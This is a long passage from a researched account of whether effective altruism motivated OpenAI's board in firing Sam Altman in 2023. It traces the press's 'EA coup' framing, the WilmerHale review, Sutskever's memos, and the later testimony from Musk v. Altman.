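Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, spoken at several effective-altruist conferences and taken over Karnofsky's seat on the OpenAI board. In 2023 she was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research centre launched with Open Philanthropy's money. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, was a trustee of the British charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism, as was William MacAskill. Both women also sat on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of the Oxford institute founded by Nick Bostrom. The Daily Beast's opinion piece *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* listed all these connections while Shear was still chief executive.

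The evidence that D'Angelo and Sutskever were effective altruists was much weaker. D'Angelo had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company Asana and had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May. Altman had signed it too, so the signature is weak evidence of effective altruism. Sutskever worried that AI might escape human control and co-led OpenAI's research on the problem, but he had no known role in the movement. Toner and McCauley could not have fired Altman by themselves, because the decision took four votes.

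Sharon Goldman, a reporter at the technology site VentureBeat, had linked OpenAI's board to effective altruism before the crisis. On 13 November, in a post that the newsletter The AI Daily Brief reproduced, she announced an article about the board's power to decide when OpenAI had built AGI. Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI’s board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023) appears to be a copy of it. The article connected D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner to the movement, and mentioned the Bankman-Fried scandal and Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that "None of our board members are effective altruists," and that the outside directors dealt with the movement only on AI safety, or to offer it the view of someone not closely involved.

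That might have been a fair description of D'Angelo. It was plainly wrong about McCauley, who helped to govern the movement's central charity, and an odd way to describe Toner's career. Effective altruism has no membership list, and plenty of people who work for its organisations avoid the label, which may be why the spokesperson thought the denial defensible. Reporters soon disputed it. The denial came before the firing, so it cannot have been an attempt to hide the reasons for it, but it looked like concealment to anyone who read it a week later alongside the directors' biographies.

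The Wall Street Journal later reported that, two days before the firing, OpenAI's managers were discussing their fear that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists".

Once the news broke, effective altruists were among the first to list the directors' connections in public. Larks (2023) posted the board's announcement on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, under the title *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*. The post went up at 21.07 on 17 November, less than an hour after the announcement if that is Greenwich time. Someone noted in the thread that two of the four remaining directors were associated with the movement. In a thread of the same title on LessWrong, a forum with many of the same readers, a commenter went through all four: Toner worked on AI safety, McCauley was a trustee of the charity, Sutskever led research on controlling advanced AI, and D'Angelo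 had signed the extinction statement.

After Shear's appointment on Sunday night, people also looked to his past statements for the board's motives. As The Daily Beast recounted, he had said in an interview that the risk of extinction from AI ought to terrify people. In September he had suggested cutting the pace of AI development from a ten to about a two, and in June he had written that he would rather see actual Nazis take over the world than flip a coin on human survival. These statements show that the directors were willing to hire someone who wanted AI to slow down, but they are weak evidence about why the directors had fired Altman two days earlier. Shear had no part in that decision, and he was not the directors' first choice. According to reports that week, they had already been turned down by Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale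 AI, neither of whom was known for wanting to slow AI down.

### From "coup" to "EA coup"

People used the word "coup" from the first day, at first with little reference to any movement. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and longtime ally of Altman, called the firing a "board coup" and compared it to Apple's removal of Steve Jobs in 1985. At a staff meeting that Friday afternoon, an employee asked Sutskever whether it was a coup. He said he understood why someone might choose the word, but that the board had been doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. His answer soon leaked. That night, the technology journalist Kara Swisher wrote that someone on Altman's side had called it a coup. On Saturday morning, *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) reported Brockman's protest.

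In these early reactions, "coup" meant a sudden removal planned in secret, regardless of the directors' beliefs. That reasonably describes what happened, even though the bylaws allowed the removal.

Marc Andreessen and his allies on X gave the firing an ideological framing. *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) reported that Andreessen posted "E/acc!", short for effective accelerationism, on Saturday afternoon and reposted a thread that led back to Matt Parlmer, the founder of General Fabrication. Parlmer told "doomer people" that they had used up their one chance on a "ridiculous stunt" and that everyone was now ready to exclude them from polite company. The account "Beff Jezos", which belonged to a founder of effective accelerationism, replied that this had always been their plan: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." The reply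 added that nobody would trust effective altruists or doomers again, and that founders should make sure their boards were friendly to e/acc. On 1 December, Forbes identified the account's owner as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had founded an AI hardware company.

These people held their views before the firing. Andreessen had already listed "Beff Jezos" among the patron saints in his October manifesto. Lichtenberg described Andreessen's posts that weekend as the equivalent of "I told you so".

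Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, had a much larger audience outside AI. Less than 48 hours after the firing, according to CoinGape's *Coinbase CEO to OpenAI Board*, he wrote that if this really was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value and investors would sue. ("Decel", short for decelerationist, is the e/acc word for someone who wants to slow technology down.) He also encouraged OpenAI's staff to leave, Coin Edition reported. Armstrong's accusation was conditional, but the cryptocurrency press paid more attention to the accusation than to the condition. CoinGape wrote in a subheading that he suspected foul play.

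Armstrong's phrase combined effective altruism, AI safety and the wish to slow AI development, which are separate things. Some effective altruists have no interest in AI, many people who work on AI safety have never belonged to the movement, and a person can want careful testing without wanting development to slow. After that weekend the three labels often appeared together, which made it easier to attack a proposal for testing as if it came from the people who had fired Altman.

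David Sacks, a venture capitalist who in 2025 became President Trump's adviser on AI, drew a lesson about ownership instead. He wanted Altman back, a board of founders and investors with "skin in the game", and the nonprofit converted into an ordinary corporation. He also thought Elon Musk should receive shares for the $40 million or more he had given OpenAI at the start. His plan would have ended the nonprofit's control regardless of what its directors believed.

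Vinod Khosla made the fullest early case in an opinion article for The Information, which Slashdot was circulating by 20 November in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of AI*. He wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and their misapplication of it could have delayed enormous benefits, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He mocked Toner's job title as the kind that gives people a false sense that they understand how innovation works. He also argued that the best companies are those run by their founders.

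Khosla disclosed that his firm had invested in OpenAI and described himself as the company's first venture investor. He had therefore accepted the board's powers in writing years earlier. His account of the directors left out half of them: D'Angelo, who had co-founded and still ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI. Like Andreessen, Khosla said the weekend confirmed what he already thought, in his case that the wrong board can damage a company.

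### Altman's campaign to return

Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race when the board fired him on a call, according to *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times article reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. He flew home to San Francisco that day. In *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, an April 2026 New Yorker article, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz write that he set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" in his $27 million house. Altman remembered stopping the "war room" for Negronis at six every evening and telling people to relax, but he also said his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the article in *OpenAI #16*, thought this fitted badly with Altman's claim that he had been prepared to accept the firing until other people fought it.

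The campaign also played out on X. On Saturday night Altman posted that he loved the OpenAI team, and many employees reposted the message with hearts. By Monday they were all posting the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* noted the coordination. The messages expressed loyalty to Altman and to colleagues, and did not mention effective altruism.

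In private, Altman and the directors were arguing about his honesty. Farrow and Marantz report that on a tense call after the firing, the directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and he told them he couldn't change his personality. The public argument was about whether the directors belonged to a cult, which suited Altman much better because it drew attention to their beliefs instead of his conduct.

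Altman's camp did not need to invent the coup reading, because its main facts were already public. Goldman had published the directors' connections on 13 November, and forum users listed them again on the evening of the firing. Andreessen had been denouncing people who worried about AI risk for months and needed no prompting to do it again. Altman's advisers were working on press coverage that weekend and may have helped the idea spread, particularly in articles published from Monday onwards, but their audience had already spent a year reading about Bankman-Fried.

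### The press version

Journalists picked up the connection to Bankman-Fried at once. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, began his Monday cryptocurrency newsletter with the coincidence that two start-ups run by men called Sam had blown up in consecutive Novembers. He linked the companies through effective altruism and predicted that the affair would make the movement even less popular. He also wrote that it was hard to know how much effective altruism had contributed and that he could not tell whether Sutskever belonged to the movement, but the headline included neither qualification.

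Sutskever had apparently led the firing, which made it harder to blame effective altruists. Roberts and The Daily Beast both cited a report in The Atlantic that he had led employees in chants of "Feel the AGI!" and had burned a wooden effigy representing an AI that did not share human goals. If anything, these stories showed a scientist worked up about OpenAI's own stated purpose and employees who chanted along with him, but they made him look like a member of some group.

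The Daily Beast gave the most complete version of the coup interpretation. It claimed that each participant believed to some degree that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity, called this belief a key tenet of effective altruism, and concluded that "a tiny group of doomsayers" had hijacked OpenAI. If everyone with this belief counts as an effective altruist, the theory fits all four directors, but the label also applies to Hinton, Bengio and Altman himself.

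The same article then turned to Washington, saying that the doomsayers' influence "doesn't stop here". It pointed to CSET's role in debates on AI policy and the nearly $100 million that Open Philanthropy had given the centre. It also mentioned Georgetown's dealings with China, and objected to an article in *Foreign Affairs* in which Toner had argued that regulation would not make the United States lose its lead over China. The article didn't connect any of this to Altman's firing. Its suggestion about CSET and China was also strange, since researchers at the centre had argued for tighter controls on selling chip-making equipment to China. Still, within four days of the firing, a writer had used it as a reason to distrust a policy research centre.

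The Economist described the same two camps differently. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023), first published on 19 November, called them "doomers", who feared extinction and wanted stricter regulation, and "boomers", who played down the danger and wanted faster progress. The camps differed in commercial position as well as philosophy. Companies in the doomer camp tended to be early leaders with money and proprietary models, while those in the boomer camp were more often smaller firms using open-source software to catch up, so each side's views about regulation matched its commercial interests fairly well.

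The Economist's division into doomers and boomers was fairer than the cult story because it applied the suspicion of self-interest to everyone. But the labels fit poorly for people who thought extinction unlikely and still wanted companies to test their models. The Economist cited Biden's executive order as a sign that regulators were receptive to the doomers, although much of the order dealt with other harms. *Doomers vs tech boomers* (Stokel-Walker, 2023) used the same labels in The Independent three days later.

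The news start-up Semafor published its article about effective altruism's part in the crisis on 21 November. It said that people with "deep ties" to the movement had occupied three of OpenAI's six board seats, and that effective altruists seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". The next day, after Altman had got his job back, the Wall Street Journal published an article on the movement, *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley* (McMillan and Seetharaman, 2023). The second half of the headline said that the belief had "fueled the blowup at OpenAI".

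The British online magazine Spiked went furthest. Its *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism* (2023), published on 26 November, insisted that the word "cult" was no exaggeration, and cited the Journal's reporting that some followers lived together or had started companies together. It compared the movement unfavourably with QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers, because, it said, politicians, civil servants and think tanks took effective altruists seriously and were "dancing to their mad tunes". Politico and The Citizens had made a similar complaint about British AI policy before the firing, but Spiked connected it to Altman, whose name gave readers a reason to care.

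The claim became a standard part of short histories of the movement. In 2024, *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?*, published in The New Atlantis, listed the firing after Bankman-Fried's fraud among effective altruism's scandals. It said the philosophy had "reportedly" driven directors to fire Altman because he wasn't taking AI safety seriously enough. Lightcap's memo and Shear's denial had done little to change this account.

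### Other explanations of the same week

Many people saw the firing as a conflict between profit and mission and never mentioned a cult. In her posts on the first night, Swisher wrote that the company's commercial direction and speed under Altman were at odds with a nonprofit side "dedicated to more safety and caution". Platformer's editor, Casey Newton, argued that the board had shifted from business towards public benefit after LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman left it. He noted that Toner and McCauley had worked in effective altruism, but treated this as one fact about a board whose job was to represent the mission.

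This explanation and the coup reading fit almost all the same facts. People who think investors should control a company will see ideologues seizing it, while those who take the charter seriously will see a charity trying to govern its own subsidiary. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* took the second view after Altman's return. It also called the firing a messily executed coup, but warned that venture capitalists and a multitrillion-dollar company now controlled OpenAI, regardless of its legal documents. It noted, too, that Altman had been trying to raise money from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds for a chip company.

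Microsoft's managers began with a more personal explanation. At 7.31 on the Sunday morning, Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, emailed the company's communications chief, copying in Nadella and others, to set out their best understanding of events. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) published the opening of the message, which was released as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*. Scott, who had better access to OpenAI's management than almost any outsider, began by saying that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman "over a variety of issues".

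On 21 November The New York Times reported another quarrel, between Altman and Toner. He had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote an academic paper that he considered critical of OpenAI and that praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot. To readers following the news, this made the firing look like a fight for control in which the directors had acted first. Effective altruism remained a possible explanation, because Toner's paper was about AI safety and OpenAI's managers were already nervous about the movement. But the other directors would have had reason to worry about a chief executive who tried to remove a director for criticising his company, even if they had no concerns about human extinction.

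Others thought the directors were simply bad at their job. The board had mishandled the announcement and the days after it, and those mistakes can be explained without reference to anyone's philosophy. Nadella still held this view when he testified in 2026 and called the directors' handling of the firing "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. Semafor had combined this explanation with the coup reading by arguing that effective altruists were peculiarly detached from practical experience.

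### Replies from effective altruists

Garrison Lovely, a journalist sympathetic to the movement, responded to Semafor the next day in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*. He agreed that Toner and McCauley had deep ties and said that OpenAI's earlier denial was false, but he found almost nothing to support the claim about D'Angelo. Long-standing effective altruists he asked did not consider D'Angelo one of them. Toner's name had appeared 87 times on the EA Forum and McCauley's 24 times, but D'Angelo's never had. Lovely also noted that Semafor had mentioned Bankman-Fried without telling readers that Bankman-Fried had once been its largest outside investor, providing $10 million of the $25 million it raised before launching.

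Lovely answered the charge of inexperience by pointing out that half of the people who fired Altman had co-founded multibillion-dollar companies and held senior posts in them. He argued that blaming effective altruism for the botched firing meant believing that its two representatives had somehow made the other two incompetent. He accepted part of the criticism, writing that the movement was young and would do better with more respect for experience and more contact with the wider world. He also wrote that it put too much faith in heroic individuals and too little in institutions, which had led it to celebrate Bankman-Fried.

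Lovely found the comparison with FTX ironic. In 2018, early employees of Bankman-Fried's trading firm, many of them effective altruists, tried to force him out for dishonesty and recklessness, but they lacked the power to do it, so they resigned. Critics later blamed effective altruists for failing to stop a chief executive whom colleagues distrusted. Critics also blamed two directors from the movement for helping to remove a chief executive they did not trust at OpenAI.

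Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had put millions of dollars into effective-altruist nonprofits and AI companies, was the most prominent supporter to express doubts. He told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. He said he was still confused about the events, but noted that traders on a prediction market expected them to harm efforts to reduce AI risk.

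Semafor presented Tallinn's remark as a backer of effective altruism questioning whether to run companies on its principles. Commenters on the EA Forum objected that he had said only that this kind of governance was not enough, which few people in AI safety had ever denied. They read him correctly. If a company's own board cannot restrain it once investors and staff object, anyone who wants restraint has to look outside the company, most obviously to law. Tallinn's remark was therefore an argument for regulation, although others were using the same events to discredit people who wanted regulation.

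On the effective-altruism movement's own forum, users in the thread *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle* argued over whether to describe the outcome as "EAs are out". One thought the phrase tribal and preferred to say that Toner and McCauley had left, adding that Larry Summers, who was joining the board, had agreed with at least some effective-altruist arguments. Another replied that, according to reporting at the time, removing effective altruists from the board had been an explicit aim inside OpenAI before the firing, so the phrase at least described what some of the people involved had wanted.

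On 28 November the blogger Scott Alexander published *In Continued Defense of Effective Altruism*. He complained that critics from left and right could agree on only two things the movement had ever done: endorsing Bankman-Fried and bungling a corporate coup at OpenAI. He answered mainly with a list of achievements, headed by an estimate that the movement's donations had saved about 200,000 lives. This was a fair reply to people who dismissed the whole movement, but it did not show whether Toner and McCauley had acted well.

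When Toner formally resigned on 29 November, she posted that the firing had been about the board's ability to supervise the company, not a wish to slow down OpenAI's work. She gave no examples of what had gone wrong. In her first interview, with the Wall Street Journal in December, she still would not explain the firing in detail, but she described the pressure to give in. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reported her claim that a company lawyer had used an "intimidation" tactic by telling the directors they would be breaking their legal duties if they stayed and OpenAI fell apart. Toner thought this was wrong, because the nonprofit's duty was to its mission, not to the company's survival.

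## What later documents and testimony say about the board's motives

The directors' reasons became public gradually over the next two and a half years. Toner began to explain them in May 2024, but some of the most detailed evidence came out only because Elon Musk sued OpenAI, which allowed lawyers to question the people involved under oath.

If effective altruists removed Altman because they feared AI, one would expect Toner and McCauley to have started the effort, and their complaints to have been about the danger or speed of OpenAI's work. At the end of November 2023, the only evidence against this explanation was a handful of denials. Shear's was the most useful because he favoured slowing AI down himself, so he had less reason than most people to find a safety motive embarrassing. However, his account was secondhand.

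### The WilmerHale review

WilmerHale conducted the outside investigation promised in November, interviewing dozens of people, including former directors, and reading more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a short summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". It also ruled out concerns about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and the company's statements to investors, customers or business partners. It attributed the firing to a loss of trust between the directors and Altman.

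This is the clearest official finding against the coup reading, particularly on the pace of development, which is what a "decel" would have objected to. But the list omits statements to the board, which were what the directors had complained about. "Product safety" most naturally means danger from something OpenAI was already selling, so the finding doesn't rule out that a director thought the ChatGPT of 2023 harmless and still believed Altman was the wrong person to control much more powerful systems later.

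WilmerHale judged the old board less harshly than most of the press had. It found that the November announcement had accurately described the directors' reasons, and that they had expected the firing to ease the company's management problems. Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that they had acted in good faith, according to O'Brien and Hadero. WilmerHale did fault the directors for moving quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns. It concluded that they had the discretion to fire him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". His conduct could have justified dismissal without requiring it, so Fortune (2024) went beyond WilmerHale's conclusion when it took this to mean that the board should not have fired him.

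The new board, on which D'Angelo still sat, expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat.

Outsiders could not check any of this because OpenAI published the summary but not the investigation report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. It is doubtful that a full written report ever existed. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz describe oral briefings in their 2026 New Yorker article. Altman told them he believed that every director who joined after his return had received one, but a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors told them that doubts about the review might make another investigation necessary. Mowshowitz, summarising the article, called the investigation "mostly fake" because it had looked for possible crimes rather than examining Altman's wider record. That seems too harsh for a review that included dozens of interviews. Still, OpenAI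 was selling products and had an obvious interest in a finding that product safety was not the problem, so the finding needed support from people outside the company.

### Toner and McCauley's account

Toner gave her first full explanation in May 2024, on The TED AI Show podcast. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) highlights her claim that the directors learned about ChatGPT's release on Twitter. She also accused Altman of failing to tell them that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, misinforming them about the company's safety processes, and lying to other directors to get her off the board. According to Toner, two executives came to the directors in October 2023 with their own accounts of Altman's behavior and supporting screenshots.

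Only one of these charges concerned safety. Toner said Altman had given the directors wrong information about the safety processes, so they could not tell how well these were working. She did not claim that OpenAI had been about to release something catastrophic. Fortune (2024) remarked that the lack of clear reasons in November had made Altman look like the victim of "clumsy amateurs". The interview made the decision look much more ordinary, but it came six months later, too late to affect the outcome.

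That same week, Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that senior managers had told the board about a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman. They also concluded that AI companies cannot govern themselves under pressure to make a profit, so governments must regulate them. They based this argument on the board's failure, and it was close to what Jaan Tallinn had said during the crisis about voluntary governance being fragile. Someone who already believed the firing was a coup could still find confirmation in the article, since two of the people who had fired Altman were now asking for regulation.

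Taylor and Larry Summers replied in the same magazine a few days later. They wrote that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern" had made it necessary to replace Altman, a broader claim than the finding OpenAI had published. They also pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That explains why nobody at OpenAI thought the launch was a major event, but it is a weaker excuse for not telling the board.

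### Two books and the safety reviews

Two books published in May 2025, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, trace the case against Altman to Sutskever and Murati and give some details of his alleged dishonesty.

Several of the incidents involved the deployment safety board, a panel that OpenAI ran with Microsoft to review new models before release. Hagey reported that in late 2022 Altman told the directors the panel had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. In another case, Altman told Murati that the company's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version, did not need the panel's review. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the relevant senior lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that idea.

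McCauley learned of a third incident when an employee asked her, as she was leaving a board meeting, whether she knew about "the breach" in India, Farrow and Marantz write in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Microsoft had released an early version of the technology there without completing a required safety review. Altman had just spent many hours briefing the directors and had not mentioned it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian release among the red flags that led to the firing.

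Nobody has suggested that these lapses harmed anyone. The directors were worried because they had found out by chance, or by asking for documents, about matters that Altman should have described to them accurately.

Hao's book gives the coup reading a little more support than Hagey's. In her account, Sutskever told the directors that he did not think Altman should have his finger on the button for AGI, and Murati was uncomfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI. These fears were about AI as well as Altman, but they came from the company's chief scientist and chief technology officer, neither of whom had any known role in effective altruism.

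### Sutskever's memos

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of the session and is the most detailed first-hand account of how the board's case against Altman developed.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said "planning" was the wrong word, because removing Altman had not seemed feasible for most of that time. He was waiting until the majority of the board was not "obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several board members left in 2023. He then talked to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner about Altman's conduct, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots.

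On the first page of a 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Most of the screenshots in the memo, and possibly all of them, came from Murati. Sutskever sent it only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. Asked what he had wanted the directors to do, he answered, "Termination." He also sent them a second memo, about Brockman.

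This sequence is hard to reconcile with the claim that effective altruists staged a coup. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for a year, Murati supplied the evidence, and D'Angelo probably asked to see it in writing. None of the three was an effective altruist in a sense that people in the movement would recognise. Sutskever also testified that he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley very often in 2023. He did wait until the votes were there and work in secret, but he was pursuing Altman's removal before Toner and McCauley were.

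Sutskever's memo was weak in some ways, and OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned him about it. He had written that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, and he had never asked Lightcap about it. He had also written, again on Murati's word, that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. He had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety panel. When Eddy asked why he had not checked with the people he named, he said that it hadn't occurred to him. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but also that no facts he had learned since had changed his view.

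He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to other witnesses, including the research manager Bob McGrew, but he did not know whether they had. He thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. This agrees with WilmerHale's criticism, which is serious because four directors removed the head of one of the world's most important companies without hearing his side, based on a file that came largely from one colleague.

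Farrow and Marantz saw the memos, along with notes that Dario Amodei kept while he worked at OpenAI, before he left to co-found Anthropic. They found no single piece of conclusive evidence in either. The memos and notes alleged that Altman had offered the same job to two people, told contradictory stories about who would appear on a live stream, and misled people about safety requirements. Any one of these could seem minor, but Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quoted some directors' conclusion that Altman's job "entrusted him with the future of humanity" and that he could not be trusted. That conclusion is more sweeping than anything in the November announcement, and it sounds much more like worry about AI.

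### Toner's paper and the attempt to remove her

The best evidence for the coup reading concerns Toner. In October 2023 she and two colleagues at CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. It relies on the idea of a costly signal, an action that convinces other people because taking it would bring losses if the promise were false. One of its examples is Anthropic, which gave up early customers and attention by holding back its chatbot Claude until a rival had released something similar. The paper credits OpenAI with publishing an account of GPT-4's risks, but argues that the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it and encouraged competitors to cut corners.

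Toner, a sitting OpenAI director, had praised a competitor's caution in print, and that competitor had close family and financial ties to her former employer. Altman told colleagues that the paper was dangerous for the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. His complaint was reasonable. Sutskever agreed, calling the article strange and "not far from obviously inappropriate" in his deposition. He had discussed Toner's departure with Altman and supported it at least once.

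Sutskever was willing to lose Toner's vote on the board only weeks before they both voted to fire Altman. He would hardly have been willing to do so if the two had belonged to a faction united by beliefs about AI.

The way Altman tried to remove Toner then became part of the case against him. According to Hagey, he told Sutskever that McCauley also thought Toner should leave, which McCauley had not said. Toner gave the same general account on the podcast and added that the directors were already talking seriously about firing Altman by then. The journalist Charles Duhigg reported Altman's version in The New Yorker in December 2023, which was that he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but had not tried to manipulate the board. The paper shows that Toner sympathised with slower releases, but it cannot have started the effort to remove Altman, because Sutskever had been considering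 that since 2022.

### "Consistent with the mission" and the call with Anthropic

In his deposition, Sutskever attributed to Toner a remark that OpenAI's employees had quoted in their letter, that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. He said that at a meeting after the firing, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent, and Sutskever remembered her putting it even more directly. Asked for his own opinion, he said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely" no.

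Toner's remark is a defensible reading of OpenAI's founding documents. OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any project that shared its values, cared about safety and was close to building AGI first. But her remark was an alarming thing to tell people who were trying to save their employer, and most directors of most organisations would never have thought it. A concern for humanity's long-term future probably did influence what Toner was prepared to risk in this case.

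The talks with Anthropic initially look worse for the directors. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the firing there was a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know who had approached whom. He heard about the proposal from Toner on a board call, then joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei. Drew's article in The Information, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, led with Sutskever's recollection that Anthropic had expressed "excitement". Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which he could not identify.

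Toner publicly disputed this as soon as the transcript came out. In a reply printed in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, she denied having made the call happen and disagreed with Sutskever's memory that the other directors had supported a merger. Only Sutskever was under oath, but he was recalling a chaotic weekend two years earlier and had already said he did not know who started the talks. It remains unresolved whether the directors wanted a merger or were only listening.

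Nobody disputes that the call took place, and Sutskever confirmed at the trial that the board had met Anthropic about the proposal. The timing is evidence against the coup reading, which would be largely right if the directors had fired Altman in order to give OpenAI to a more cautious rival. No one has produced evidence of any contact with Anthropic about a merger before the firing, and by Saturday the directors needed somebody who could run an AI laboratory at risk of collapse. They also approached Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, who had nothing to do with effective altruism. Still, directors with different friends and opinions might not have thought of Anthropic so quickly.

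Two years after the crisis, OpenAI's lawyers were still pursuing the idea that these connections mattered. Eddy asked Sutskever whether Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, whether Open Philanthropy was associated with Holden Karnofsky, whether Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, and whether she and her brother Dario were both at Anthropic. She also asked how often Toner and McCauley had come to the office. Sutskever's lawyer objected that this was irrelevant and a waste of time, and Eddy replied that she very much disagreed. Sutskever confirmed the family ties but knew only vaguely about Toner's past at Open Philanthropy. The exchange established nothing about why the directors had acted.

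### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a profit-making business went to trial in federal court in Oakland in April 2026. Altman's firing was a side issue, but Musk's lawyers brought up the old board's complaints to argue that Altman should not be believed. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. His side had an interest in connecting Altman's honesty with safety, just as OpenAI's lawyers had an interest in connecting Toner with Anthropic.

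In video testimony shown to the jury, Murati said Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, undermined her and was sometimes deceptive. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quoted a Business Insider report in which she said her issue with him was "Sam creating chaos", not safety. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) noted that she had still wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify the firing more fully.

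However, Murati also testified about a safety review. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, reported her sworn statement that Altman had lied to her about the safety standards for a new model. According to Futurism, he had falsely told her that the legal team had cleared the model to bypass the internal safety board. Her testimony fills a gap in Sutskever's memo, since he had known of the incident only through her. Murati evidently saw it as bad management, but a director responsible for OpenAI's mission could as easily have seen it as a safety problem.

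Toner, also on video, said that the effort began when Sutskever contacted her to confide his concerns. She described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She also mentioned his manipulation of board processes and the concerns of two senior managers. Her accounts of how she learned of the ChatGPT launch differ slightly. On the podcast she said that the board had learned of it on Twitter, but in Slashdot's extract from her testimony, she heard of it after an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Altman didn't tell her in either version. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) quoted her as saying that she was used to the board not being informed.

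Shivon Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT came out and left in 2023, supported Toner on this. She testified that the whole board had complained about the launch. She had also been uneasy about a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear energy start-up in which Altman and Brockman had both invested, though they had disclosed this. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so jurors had good reason to treat her evidence with care. But she is not an effective altruist, and by her account the complaints about Altman's candour began a year before he was fired.

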